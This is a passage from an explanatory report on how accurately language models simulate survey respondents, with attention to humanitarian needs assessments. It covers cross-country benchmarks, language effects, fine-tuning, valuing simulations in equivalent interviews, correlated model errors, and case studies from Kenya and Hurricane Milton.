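Scores varied widely between surveys. Claude scored 67 on a set of American opinion questions, 48 on Afrobarometer, which surveys people in African countries, 45 on the European Social Survey and 44 on GlobalOpinionQA. On Latinobarómetro, which covers Latin America, it scored 20, and three of the other four leading models scored 6 or less. These comparisons are rough, because the same error in points lowers the score more when real answers are close to an even split. An even split is also a much weaker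 baseline than a lookup table, so a score of 48 on Afrobarometer does not show that a model would be more accurate than an average of earlier African surveys.

Scores fell when the models had to estimate the answers of a particular group instead of a whole population. The average drop was 10 points for groups defined by how religious people are, 4.5 for income groups and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so these drops are close to worst cases.

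SimBench also supports the idea that chatbot training flattens opinion. It compared 13 models before and after that training. The training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the trained versions did worse on the most divisive questions.

### Changing the language of the question

If a model has learned what Russians think from Russian text, asking it questions in Russian might produce answers closer to Russian opinions. Durmus and colleagues tested this with questions that the model translated into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and that native speakers on the team checked. The answers did not move toward those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians.

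One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protest. When researchers asked the model in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose yes, as 57% of people in Turkey did. When they asked in Turkish without naming a country, it chose no and defended free speech. The model did not take the language of the prompt as a sign of whose opinion the researchers wanted.

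In later work, *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found only small differences in accuracy between the World Values Survey in English and in its official Chinese translation. However, Chinese, Russian and Turkish all have a great deal of text online, and these results may not hold for languages that have little.

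European Union elections allow simulated survey respondents to be tested across many languages at once. Before the June 2024 vote, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024), in *United in Diversity?*, gave GPT the profiles of real survey participants in every member state and had it predict how they would vote. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) reports that the predictions were also far from the actual results. A later Czech study, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), summarizes the European findings as showing that prompts with background traits alone did poorly, to a degree that varied by country and language. Comparing countries cannot show whether country or language matters more, because Czechs and Germans, for example, differ in their parties as well as their languages.

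The Czech researchers chose their country partly because Czech has much less text online than English. Their benchmark is a survey of 3,880 adults with more than 130 questions on topics such as trust in institutions and belief in conspiracy theories. They point out that a model's ability in English does not show how well it will do in Czech, and that in an earlier study of 14 languages the political leaning of models' answers changed with the language.

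Survey researchers compare scores from two languages only after checking that the questions measure the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. If a Lithuanian question about anxiety also picks up tiredness, a higher Lithuanian score does not mean that Lithuanians are more anxious. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test on a Lithuanian questionnaire, this problem arises twice for a simulated respondent, because the model learned mostly from English and then has to answer in Lithuanian.

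Lithuanian and Czech are national languages with newspapers, schoolbooks and online encyclopedias. Many people who fled the attacks in Ancuabe speak Makhuwa, which has far less written text of any kind, so success in Lithuanian would be weak evidence that a simulation would work in Makhuwa.

### Three causes of error

A simulation can misjudge a country because the model was trained on too little text from it, because the question's meaning changed before it reached the model, or because most of the text about the country comes from outsiders. An agency should try to tell these causes apart, because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

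Durmus and colleagues suspect that models simulate some countries poorly because their training data contains too little text from those countries. Their own model had learned mostly from English, and most of the people who rated its replies during training were North Americans. SimBench gives this explanation some support. Across eight models, simulation scores correlated strongly with scores on a test of broad knowledge (0.94) and much less with scores on competition mathematics (0.48). Models that know more about the world seem to simulate people better, so more text from a country should help. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, though. There is far more text in Spanish and Portuguese than in most African languages, yet the leading models did worse on Latinobarómetro than on Afrobarometer.

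Errors caused by changes in how a question is presented can look like ignorance of a country. On 13 of Wang's 42 questions, the answer scale was reversed, so that, for example, a low number meant strong agreement. The models ranked the countries backwards on 10 of these. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation with the real ranking was -0.82, so the most accepting countries tended to come out as the least accepting. Real respondents saw a card with the answers in words, but the models received only a range such as 1 to 5. When Wang added words for the two ends of the scale, most of the reversals disappeared. The models had learned roughly how the countries compare but had applied the scale backwards.

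Wang wrote all the prompts in English, so translation did not cause that failure. But translation can easily cause the same kind of error, for instance if a translator turns "not very worried" into a phrase closer to "not worried". Hu and colleagues avoided this risk by using the official English version of every question, even when interviewers had asked it in another language. Their scores therefore do not show how well a model would answer a questionnaire in Hausa or Quechua. An agency can check for translation errors cheaply by having local speakers translate the questions, labelling every answer in words, and seeing whether the simulated results change.

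The third cause is harder to remove. Wang's models did best on trust in the police, parliament and the courts, subjects on which journalists and researchers often compare countries, with correlations near 0.80. They did worse on income, health and how safe people feel walking alone after dark, for which there is no well-known ranking of countries. Wang suggests that the models reproduce what people say publicly about a country rather than what its residents report about their own lives. This reading is tentative because the reversed scales account for much of the difference between questions, but it fits the answer about Russian morals and the results of Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, whose models often described American minorities the way outsiders do.

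Translation would not help here, and more text would help only if it came from the residents. Income, health and safety are also central to a needs assessment. A simulation of a Sudanese town might therefore be accurate about whether people trust the government but wrong about whether women feel safe fetching water.

### Training on survey answers

Most of these tests used models as their developers released them. Cao and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model by training it further on examples built from the World Values Survey. Each example contained a question, its answer options, the name of a country and the real share of people there who chose each option. The training adjusted the model until its probabilities for the options came close to the real shares.

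The researchers trained seven models on 150 questions from 46 countries. They held out eight African countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, a group of medium-income countries, such as Peru and Malaysia, and a set of questions. The table shows results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a similarity score that is 1 when the predicted and real shares are identical.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
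|---|---|---|
| New questions, countries used in training | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| Familiar questions, African countries left out | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries left out | 0.589 | 0.783 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions even for countries that were not in the training data. The improvement was smaller for new questions, and for those it was almost the same whether or not the country had been included in training. On a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes, the fine-tuned model picked a country's most common answer 56% of the time, up from 47%.

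Most of this gain came from learning how people everywhere tend to answer these questions, rather than from learning about particular countries. When the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one as a control, the score for the left-out African countries on familiar questions was still 0.826, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained. The model could score well by repeating the typical answer of the 46 training countries, and its predictions varied less from country to country than the real answers did. Wang's neighbour average suggests that a plain average of the training countries' real answers might do nearly as well, at least for questions already asked elsewhere.

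*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports larger benefits for new questions, using four models trained on one family of American surveys. The training cut the error in the predicted shares by 32% to 46% on new topics, compared with the best alternative method, and by 39% to 42% on a separate American survey. Both surveys cover the same national population, so these tests did not involve a new country.

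Aid agencies could probably use such training, because REACH and UNHCR ask households in many countries similar questions and could train a model on the answers. The tests suggest that the model would do best on standard questions in a country similar to those already surveyed. It would help less with a question that an agency is asking for the first time, such as whether people who have just fled want to return home or move on.

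## How many interviews a simulation can replace

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a simulation's accuracy in respondents. A simulation is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are, on average, as close to the truth as those from a poll of 20 randomly chosen people. This measure is more useful to an agency deciding how many people to interview than correlations or scores out of 100, which do not translate into interviews saved.

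### Counting in respondents

The calculation starts with the variance of one person's answer, which Bang and colleagues call V. Suppose 60% of a population would answer yes to a question and 40% no. Someone who asks one person and reports the answer as the result for everyone will report either 100% yes or 100% no. After a yes, both shares are off by 0.4, and the squared errors add up to 0.32. After a no, both are off by 0.6, and the squared errors add up to 0.72. A yes comes up 60% of the time, so V, the average of these two sums, is 0.48.

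If a single interview has a mean squared error of V, a poll of n people has an error of V/n. With 100 interviews, this is 0.0048, which corresponds to an error of about 5 percentage points for each answer option. A simulation with a mean squared error of G is as accurate as a poll of r people, where G = V/r, so r = V/G.

If a simulation predicts 70/30 on the 60/40 question, its squared error is 0.02. Dividing 0.48 by 0.02 gives 24, so the simulation is about as accurate as asking 24 people. On a question like this, a simulation worth 23 interviews is typically off by about 10 points per option, and one worth 15 is off by about 13. Because a model can get one question right by luck, Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing.

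Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, had already proposed a related measure of how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the margin of error becomes misleading. In their illustration, the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%. The margin around the model's share is wide enough to include 40% with a handful of simulated answers, but not with 18 or more. They looked for the largest number of simulated answers whose margin still included the truth on most questions with known answers. By this measure GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on American opinion questions, but all eight models they tested were worth about 20 or fewer on whether pupils would answer maths questions correctly. These figures are not interchangeable with those of Bang and colleagues, who applied a version of the older formula to their own data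 and got numbers about half as large, though it ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### What sixteen models were worth

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers, from small ones that run on a single graphics card to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received a description of the population, a question and its answer options, and had to state, without searching the web, the percentage who chose each option. Having models answer as sixteen different personas and averaging the answers took more computing and did not consistently help. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents with personas and 23 when it stated percentages directly.

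The questions came mainly from two sets. One had 961 questions from seven survey programmes, whose results were public before the models' training ended. The other had 250 questions from polls that nine organizations conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all the models had been trained.

On the older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents, and on the new polls 7 to 49. Among free alternatives, splitting the answers evenly was worth 4 respondents on the older surveys, and using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10. The latter beat all five of the models that anyone can download, which were worth 6 to 8.

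The table shows how much worth depends on the population. OLMo 3 7B was the weakest model overall and Claude Fable 5.2 the strongest.

| Survey | Even split | OLMo 3 7B | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 7 | 8 | 345 |
| OpinionQA (Pew surveys of Americans) | 3 | 8 | 79 |
| European Social Survey | 7 | 9 | 45 |
| International Social Survey Programme | 5 | 7 | 27 |
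| Afrobarometer | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Latinobarómetro | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| New polls, United States | 5 | 6 | 54 |
| New polls, other countries | 7 | 9 | 44 |

Models scored higher on the new polls than on most of the older surveys because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. The strongest model was worth nine times as many interviews as the weakest on the new American polls, but only about three and a half times as many on Afrobarometer.

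The simulation also did better on familiar questions. Among 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 could replace 75 respondents on those asked in more than one week, such as tracking questions, and 28 on those asked only once. Questions written for a particular emergency would be closer to those asked only once.

### A sign of memorization

The model was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. A sample of 345 would give an error of under 3 points on a question that splits 60/40. Bang and colleagues suspect memorization, meaning that the model reproduced published results from its training data instead of predicting them. The General Social Survey is one of the most cited surveys in the world, and its results appear in textbooks, papers and news reports.

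The evidence is only suggestive, because the figure is based on 21 questions and a model might know American attitudes well enough to do very well without having memorized any table. But Claude Fable 5.2 came out at 54 on the new American polls, which no model could have memorized. The models ranked almost the same on the new polls as on the older surveys, so memorization does not explain why some models are better than others.

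A model that declines to recall published survey results may still have learned roughly what they were. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers asked three models for the published 2022 results of the General Social Survey, ten times for each question, and told them to answer only if they recalled the figures. The models declined every time. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports the same outcome in 180 requests. When the researchers then removed the option to decline, the two models that complied were off by about 7 points on average, slightly less than when simply asked for estimates.

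An unpublished needs assessment leaves nothing to memorize. Scores on famous surveys may therefore overstate how well a model would do on one.

### Adding a simulation to real interviews

A simulation as accurate as interviewing 15 people can add to a survey even if it cannot replace one. Bang and colleagues treat the simulated result as if it came from r extra people and take a weighted average of it and the survey result. If n randomly chosen people answer the survey, the combined estimate is as accurate as n + r interviews.

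In Ancuabe, 28% of 100 households named health among their most urgent needs. Suppose a simulation had estimated 50% and was worth 15 respondents. The combined estimate would be (28 × 100 + 50 × 15) / 115, or about 31%. If the agency gave the simulation the same weight as the 100 interviews, it would get 39%. Over many questions, that mistake would nearly double the squared error compared with using the interviews alone, and 53 interviews with no simulation would have been more accurate.

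Smaller mistakes about r do little harm. Any weight up to twice the true worth still improves on the interviews alone, and a weight of three times the true worth raises the squared error by at most 12.5%. To check this, the researchers estimated each model's worth on some surveys and used it on others. Some estimates were far too low and a few were about twice the true figure, but adding the simulation improved the result in all 128 combinations of model and survey, whether the real sample had 5, 20 or 100 people.

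Simulation helps most when there are very few interviews. In the same kind of test, it turned 5 real respondents into the equivalent of 29, and 100 into 123. REACH's plan for Somalia has a 10-point margin of error, which requires about 68 randomly chosen households for each population group in a district. Adding a simulation equivalent to 15 households would cut that margin to about 9 points. Used alone, the simulation would have a margin of about 21 points.

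This comparison slightly understates the simulation's value, because REACH interviews several households in each area. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each interview adds less information than one with a randomly sampled household. If this clustering doubled the variance, REACH would need 136 interviews to match 68 random ones, and a simulation equivalent to 15 random interviews would replace 30 of REACH's.

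### Why more models add little

Combining the sixteen models added little to using the best one alone. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model. On the new polls, the combination was worth 50 and the best model 49. These results overstate the value of the combinations, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing the real answers. Averaging several polls usually improves an estimate because their errors partly cancel. If the models' errors were unrelated, their separate worths would add up to 207 respondents on the older surveys and 331 on the new polls.

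Adding a second model to a stronger one typically raised the number of interviews the simulation could replace by 2.7%. Asking the same model twice and averaging the answers raised it by 1% to 3%. Similarly, combining GPT with Claude left the error about the same in Verasight's THESEUS study.

Combining the models helps little because they mostly make the same mistakes. A weaker model tends to repeat the errors of a stronger one and add some of its own. Bang and colleagues suggest that models without web search have learned from much the same public record and so miss the same information. The same problem appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in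 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, so choosing better models may not make their combined answers more accurate.

Agreement between models is therefore a poor check on their answers. Measured by squared distance, the two strongest models' estimates were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model misestimated a share by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. If two chatbots give an agency the same answer about what a displaced community needs, the agency has learned little more than it would from asking one.

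*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of the error is shared. Six models from four families answered 60 questions from GlobalOpinionQA as people from 12 countries, including Kenya, Jordan, Lebanon and Pakistan. All six models shared 58% of the variation in the errors. About two-thirds of that shared variation was also the same in every country.

If every model overstates trust in the government by 12 points in both Kenya and Jordan, the models won't disagree in a way that reveals the mistake, but the estimated difference between the two countries will still be right because the 12 points cancel. So disagreement was a better warning sign for differences between countries than for the share in one country. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly more than ten points off. A wrong estimate of a single country's share showed more disagreement than an acceptable one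 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For differences between countries, the figure was 87%.

Even there, the warning was far from sufficient. Of the differences that the data could settle, 63.7% were wrong. If researchers had sent the fifth with the most disagreement to human interviewers, 54.8% of the rest would still have been wrong. The six models are older and weaker than the best that Bang and colleagues tested, so current models would probably make fewer errors. But the 93% figure indicates that current models still share their errors.

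Real answers from other countries removed some of the shared error. Zerhoudi measured the models' error on each question in seven of the countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error from 19.4 points to 12.9. This works only where someone has already asked the same question in other countries, which is true of standard questions about food and water but not of a question about a particular attack.

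### Why real answers help more

Bang and colleagues then included in the prompt the published results of some questions from the weekly American poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, and asked the models to predict the results of others. The table shows how many interviews Claude Fable 5.2 was worth.

| What the researchers added | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 |
| The estimates of twelve other models | 32.7 |
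| Real results for 3 other questions | 38.5 |
| Real results for 10 other questions | 45.3 |
| Real results for half the survey, about 29 questions | 50.5 |

Three real results helped about five times as much as twelve extra models. The gain was largest when the prompt included a question from the same set, such as a rating of one politician when the model had to predict the rating of another. On such questions, Claude Fable 5.2 went from being worth 23 interviews to being worth 125. Without a closely related question in the prompt, the four models that gained most improved by 28% to 41%, and the others by 2% to 19%.

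Showing the model results from the same survey raised its worth from 30 interviews to 54. Showing it 29 results from other pollsters' surveys in the same week raised its worth only to 31, and results from the previous week's poll raised it to 33. Some of the gain from same-survey results may not reflect better knowledge of the public. If a pollster's sample leans toward Democrats, seeing half its results will help a model reproduce that lean in the other half, which brings the model closer to the poll without making it more accurate about the public.

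The largest gain came from estimating results for twenty subgroups, defined by traits such as age, sex, education and party. Without any real results in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as interviewing 27 people from the group. Assuming that every group answered like the whole population was as accurate as interviewing 15. When the researchers put the real result for the whole population in the prompt, the model's estimates were as accurate as interviewing 163.

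Most of this gain comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates that 45% of all households and 55% of households headed by women want cash, and a survey then finds that 60% of all households do. The model was 15 points too low overall and probably too low by a similar amount for households headed by women. Its predicted 10-point gap may still be right, so the corrected estimate for households headed by women is 70%. Making this correction by hand raised the number of interviews Claude Fable 5.2 could replace from 27 to 116, and the model did better still when the real survey result was in its prompt.

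When errors are strongly correlated, a second model adds little, but a real answer is valuable because it reveals one estimate's error, which can then be used to correct a related estimate. Suppose the two errors are of equal size and have correlation ρ. Averaging two models multiplies the number of interviews that one model can replace by 2/(1 + ρ), while correcting one estimate with the known error of a related one multiplies it by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.8, the second model adds 11%, while the correction multiplies the number by 2.5. If the correlation is below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate worse.

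These results also help explain why earlier tests found models so poor at describing groups. Ratto's models, which did worse than giving every group the survey average, had to estimate both the overall level and the differences between groups. Bang and colleagues tested eleven GPT and Claude models on groups, and only about half clearly beat the average when given no real results. When given the overall result, all eleven did, and they did so again on two later polls held back for a final check. Three small open models could not use the overall result and remained less accurate than the average on groups defined by party. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers to protect people's data should therefore not expect the same gain.

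An agency with a fixed budget should still put its questions to people. The researchers compared two ways of using 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding the simulation was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions each, and having the model predict the other half from their answers, was equivalent to surveying 72.

A recent survey did better than any of the simulations. For 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated, typically after 12 days, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents, while the models were worth between 18 and 86. Old results lose value as opinions change, and an attack or a flood can suddenly make them useless, just when an agency would most want a substitute for new interviews.

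### What this means in a crisis

None of these tests involved a displaced population or a needs assessment. Of the 250 new questions, 149 came from the United States, 81 from Britain, Australia and Canada, and 20 from five countries in Western Europe. Most were about politics around the time of an American election. The gains for subgroups come from American surveys, and the models' training data contains much more about how the old differ from the young, or Republicans from Democrats, than about how newly displaced Somalis differ from their hosts.

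The closest evidence comes from Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, where the best model was worth 13 to 17 respondents. Those surveys cover settled national populations and ask mostly about opinions, so a simulation of people who fled last month could well be worth less.

Newer models may not close the gap quickly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 open models on World Values Survey questions. Models that scored higher on general tests were also much better at simulating Canadians, and general ability explained 60% of the variation in their accuracy. It explained only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The link between general ability and accuracy was weaker for places whose cities appeared less often in a sample of training text. In a separate series of small models, more computing power steadily improved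 the predictions for Myanmar, so progress is possible. Ziems, Held and colleagues still caution against simulating under-represented populations.

Worth is also an average, and errors vary widely between questions. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than its average worth of 23 on three out of four of the older questions, yet the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. If an agency simulated a questionnaire of 30 questions, three might account for half the error, and the agency could not reliably tell from the output which three. One could be the question about whether families have safe water. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for single questions with high stakes and for populations with little presence online, and a needs assessment usually involves both. They also advise full human samples for any analysis of how answers relate to one another,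 because they scored each question separately.

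## Two surveys on needs: Kenya and Hurricane Milton

The questions in a needs assessment are mostly about circumstances, such as what a family ate yesterday or whether it has received any help. Two studies have tested language models on such questions. One used them to simulate a phone survey in Kenya, and the other used them to fill in missing answers to a survey of Floridians who had just been through Hurricane Milton. Neither study covered displaced people, but their questions were closer to an aid agency's than those in the polls and values surveys used in most earlier tests.

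### What Kenyans ate

GeoPoll, which runs phone surveys in Africa, Asia and Latin America, dialled random Kenyan numbers in September 2024 and interviewed 1,012 adults, nearly all of them in Swahili. The interviews lasted about 26 minutes and covered food, media, attitudes to AI and humanitarian aid. Lau, Becker and Kibuacha (2024), in *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?*, then tried to reproduce the answers. For each respondent, they wrote a persona with the same age, sex, province, schooling and occupation. The persona also stated whether the home was in a town and whether it had a computer, a television and internet access.

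The researchers gave the same questionnaire to two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, once in English and once in Swahili, which produced four simulated copies of the survey. When a simulated respondent did not follow the instructions, the researchers discarded its answers and ran it again.

One set of questions asked which of 13 food groups people had eaten at each meal the day before. The table shows the percentage who named each food.

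| Food and meal | Real people | Llama, English | Llama, Swahili | GPT, English | GPT, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals at breakfast | 72 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cereals at supper | 93 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetables at breakfast | 7 | 96 | 73 | 40 | 91 |
| Sweets at breakfast | 70 | 34 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Meat at lunch | 6 | 98 | 57 | 100 | 97 |

Almost all the Kenyans surveyed ate cereals at supper, but almost none of the simulated ones did. Averaged over the 13 food groups, the simulations were off by 24 to 38 percentage points, depending on the meal, the model and the language. Predicting that nobody ate anything would have been off by about 26 points at breakfast, 21 at lunch and 25 at supper. Only one of the twelve simulated meals was more accurate than that prediction, by less than a point.

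Lau and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little text about Kenyan meals. This can hardly explain the missing cereals, because even a model with no information about Kenya should predict that people eat bread, rice or maize. The question's format may explain more. Respondents could name several foods, and Verasight found in its American tests that when people can choose several answers, models tend to omit some options entirely, including ones that more than 5% of real people choose. The same thing seems to have happened when the Kenyan survey asked which apps and websites people had used in the past week. TikTok appeared in 69% of real answers and in no more than 1% of the answers in any simulation.

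Needs assessments often use this format, as the one in Ancuabe did. An agency simulating such a question could try asking the model about each need separately, although Lau and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

### Television, shopping and aid

The simulations also greatly overstated how many Kenyans used the internet, computers and Netflix. About 65% of the real respondents went online every week, compared with 95% to 100% of the simulated ones. Of the real respondents who went online, 14% used a laptop or desktop computer and 5% had watched Netflix in the past four weeks. In the simulations, at least 97% used a computer and between 54% and 99% watched Netflix. The personas stated whether the household owned a computer, but the models gave this too little weight.

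The questions about humanitarian aid matter most to an agency. The table again gives percentages.

| Answer | Real people | Llama, English | Llama, Swahili | GPT, English | GPT, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received aid in the last two years | 8 | 17 | 4 | 21 | 91 |
| Aid reaches the areas that need it most | 21 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Local authorities are among the most effective providers | 84 | 71 | 70 | 86 | 59 |
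| The Kenya Red Cross is among them | 27 | 67 | 76 | 95 | 49 |
| UN agencies are among them | 7 | 80 | 69 | 98 | 92 |

A UN agency that relied on any of these simulations would have concluded that most Kenyans rated it among the best providers of aid, when only 7% of the real respondents named it. Aid organizations write much of what appears online about aid in Kenya, which may be why the simulated respondents rated them so highly. However, the simulated respondents were more doubtful than the real ones that aid reaches the areas that need it most.

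Lau and colleagues found no consistent advantage for English or Swahili, in line with the small effects of language in the cross-country tests. But the choice of language could change individual estimates greatly. GPT-4o-mini put the share of people who had received aid at 21% in English and 91% in Swahili, for the same personas and question.

### Schooling and hunger

In Kenya as elsewhere, people with little schooling tend to earn less and so are more likely to go hungry. Lau and colleagues checked whether the simulations preserved this link, using three questions about the past 30 days: whether the household had had no food at all, whether anyone had gone to sleep hungry, and whether anyone had gone a whole day and night without eating. They counted people who said it had happened at least three times.

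The real respondents showed the expected link on all three questions. The four simulations reproduced it in four of twelve cases. GPT-4o-mini reproduced it on two questions in English and one in Swahili, while Llama reproduced it on one in English and none in Swahili. The test was lenient because it checked only the direction of the link, not its size.

In the English version of Llama's answers, 96% of people who had not finished primary school said that their home had repeatedly run out of food, as did 96% of those who had finished secondary school. Yet 98% of the same simulated population had eaten meat at lunch the day before. Llama had apparently given a plausible answer to each question, with poor Kenyans going hungry in one and a typical lunch including meat in another, without making the answers consistent. An analyst would see either a famine or a prosperous country, depending on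 whether they looked only at the hunger questions or only at the meals.

### Personas that changed jobs

The questionnaire first asked respondents about themselves, so each simulated person had to report the schooling and occupation that the researchers had just given it. Three of the four simulations did this almost perfectly. The exception was Llama with the questions in Swahili. Manual workers made up 25% of the personas, but none of the simulated people said they did manual work, and 38% claimed a professional, technical or managerial job, against 15% of the personas. Only 16% reported higher education, although 31% of the personas had it, and 34% said they had left primary school early, against 11% of the personas.

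Lau and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that Llama may process Swahili text badly. The errors fit that explanation. The share of manual workers fell by 24 points and the share of professionals rose by 24, while farm workers stayed at 25%, as would happen if Llama interpreted the personas correctly but misinterpreted one of the Swahili answer options. The study's example persona is in English, so Llama may also have had to match an English description with a Swahili list.

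Asking simulated respondents to repeat what the prompt has told them is therefore a simple test of whether a model can handle a questionnaire in a given language. A model that fails cannot be trusted with harder questions in that language. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted, because the three simulations that passed still reported no cereals in any meal.

### Is the benchmark good enough?

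The phone survey also has weaknesses. Its response rate was 2.7%, or about one completed interview for every 37 numbers that belonged, or might have belonged, to an eligible adult. GeoPoll set quotas to match the 2019 census on age, sex, province and urban or rural residence, but it set none for schooling, and people with less schooling are harder to reach by phone. The survey may therefore understate hunger in Kenya.

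These weaknesses do not explain the simulations' errors. Each persona copied a real respondent, so any overrepresentation of educated people was the same in the survey and the simulations. People who answer calls from strangers may also differ from other people in ways the personas do not describe, but this could not produce gaps of 90 points. If the phone survey had overstated the share of Kenyans who eat cereals at supper by 20 points, the simulations would still have been about 70 points off.

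GeoPoll has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interviews, and it also sells African speech recordings to companies that train AI models. It published detailed figures on food, media use and aid, so readers can check its conclusions on those subjects, but it published none from its questions about AI. It used only one style of prompt and ran each persona once, so a more careful simulation might have done better.

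The larger limit is that both models were small and are now more than two years old. Hu and colleagues warn strongly against using small models for simulation. The Kenyan results show how badly a simulation can fail, but the best current models would probably avoid the crudest errors, such as simulating a country without cereals.

Newer tests in the region are largely inconclusive. GeoPoll repeated its study with more advanced models and described the differences from the real survey as "almost always wrong", but gave no figures. GeoPoll's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Archives* (2026) describes testing and tightening a research design as one of the company's few uses for simulated respondents.

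Researchers elsewhere have mostly asked about other subjects. *Beyond WEIRD* compared real and simulated answers in the United States and two countries that earlier studies had left out, one of them Saudi Arabia, but on sustainability, financial literacy and women in paid work. In Bangladesh, Prama, Dodds and Danforth found that on questions specific to the culture, real people did better than personas from every model they tried, with especially large gaps in empathy and credibility (*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*). None of these studies included displaced people.

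### A hurricane survey in five stages

In the Kenyan test, models had to replace a survey. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, May 2026) examined the more modest task of helping with one. It used answers from 946 Floridians who had filled in an online questionnaire in the weeks after Hurricane Milton in 2024. Sixteen questions covered people's background, eight covered how they spent their time, and eight covered the storm, including when they started to prepare, how stressful it was and how much it disrupted their lives. The researchers set aside 189 respondents for testing and let some versions of the model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, draw on the answers of the other 757.

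They tried the model at five stages of a survey, beginning with questionnaire design. Claude compared the questions with a standard theory of why people protect themselves from danger. It judged that the questionnaire covered the time preparation takes but had no questions on how severe people expected the storm to be or whether they thought precautions would work. This was a fair description of a survey about time pressure, although no panel of experts did the same exercise for comparison.

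Claude did poorly at the next step, choosing the sample. It ranked eight groups by how likely a survey after a hurricane was to miss them, and the correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.12. The researchers had set 0.5 as the threshold for a useful planning tool. Claude ranked Black residents first, but their share of the sample was within a percentage point of their share of Florida's adults. It ranked people earning over $150,000 last, but they were the second most under-represented group. It was nearly right about Hispanic residents, whom it ranked second. They had the largest gap, making up 26% of the population and 11% of the sample.

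At the pilot stage, Claude predicted from background alone how each of the 189 people would answer the 16 questions on time and the storm. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.06 points on a five-point scale. The best of six versions that also used other respondents' real answers, from 757 completed questionnaires, was off by 0.99, only about 6% less. The version that looked up the most similar respondents was off by 1.10, which was worse than using no real answers.

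Predictions about time use were more accurate than predictions about the storm. Age, job and family size are good clues to how busy someone is. Preparation also depends on how dangerous people thought the storm would be and what they had learned from earlier storms, and the personas did not include this information. An error of one step is the difference between "somewhat" and "very". The researchers consider this accuracy good enough for testing a questionnaire before it goes out, but not for estimating anything about a population.

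### Why an answer is missing

The fourth stage was imputation, which works well or badly depending on why the answers are missing.

Missing answers are easiest to handle when they are accidental, as when a phone line drops at random, because the remaining answers are still a fair sample. They are harder to handle when some groups reply less often than others, but an analyst can still correct for this if the survey recorded who belongs to each group and the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. For example, if poor households skip a question twice as often as rich ones, the analyst can give each poor household's answer more weight. Statisticians call such gaps "missing at random", a confusing name, because they are random only among people who look alike in the data.

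The worst case is when answers are missing because of what they would have been. Suppose a storm hits a district of 1,000 households. An aid agency phones all of them and 600 reply, of whom 240, or 40%, have no clean water. If the other 400 were at work or had changed their number, they probably resemble those who replied, and about 40% of the district lacks clean water. But they may not have replied because the storm destroyed the phone mast and the water pipes on the same streets. If 360 of those 400 lack clean water, the share for the district is 60%.

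The agency would have the same 600 answers in both situations, so it can't use them to work out which one it is in. It can conclude only that the true share of households without water lies between 24%, if every silent household has water, and 64%, if none does. Knowing people's age or income doesn't solve the problem either, because of two neighbours with the same age and income, one may have had a tree fall on the house and be the one who doesn't answer.

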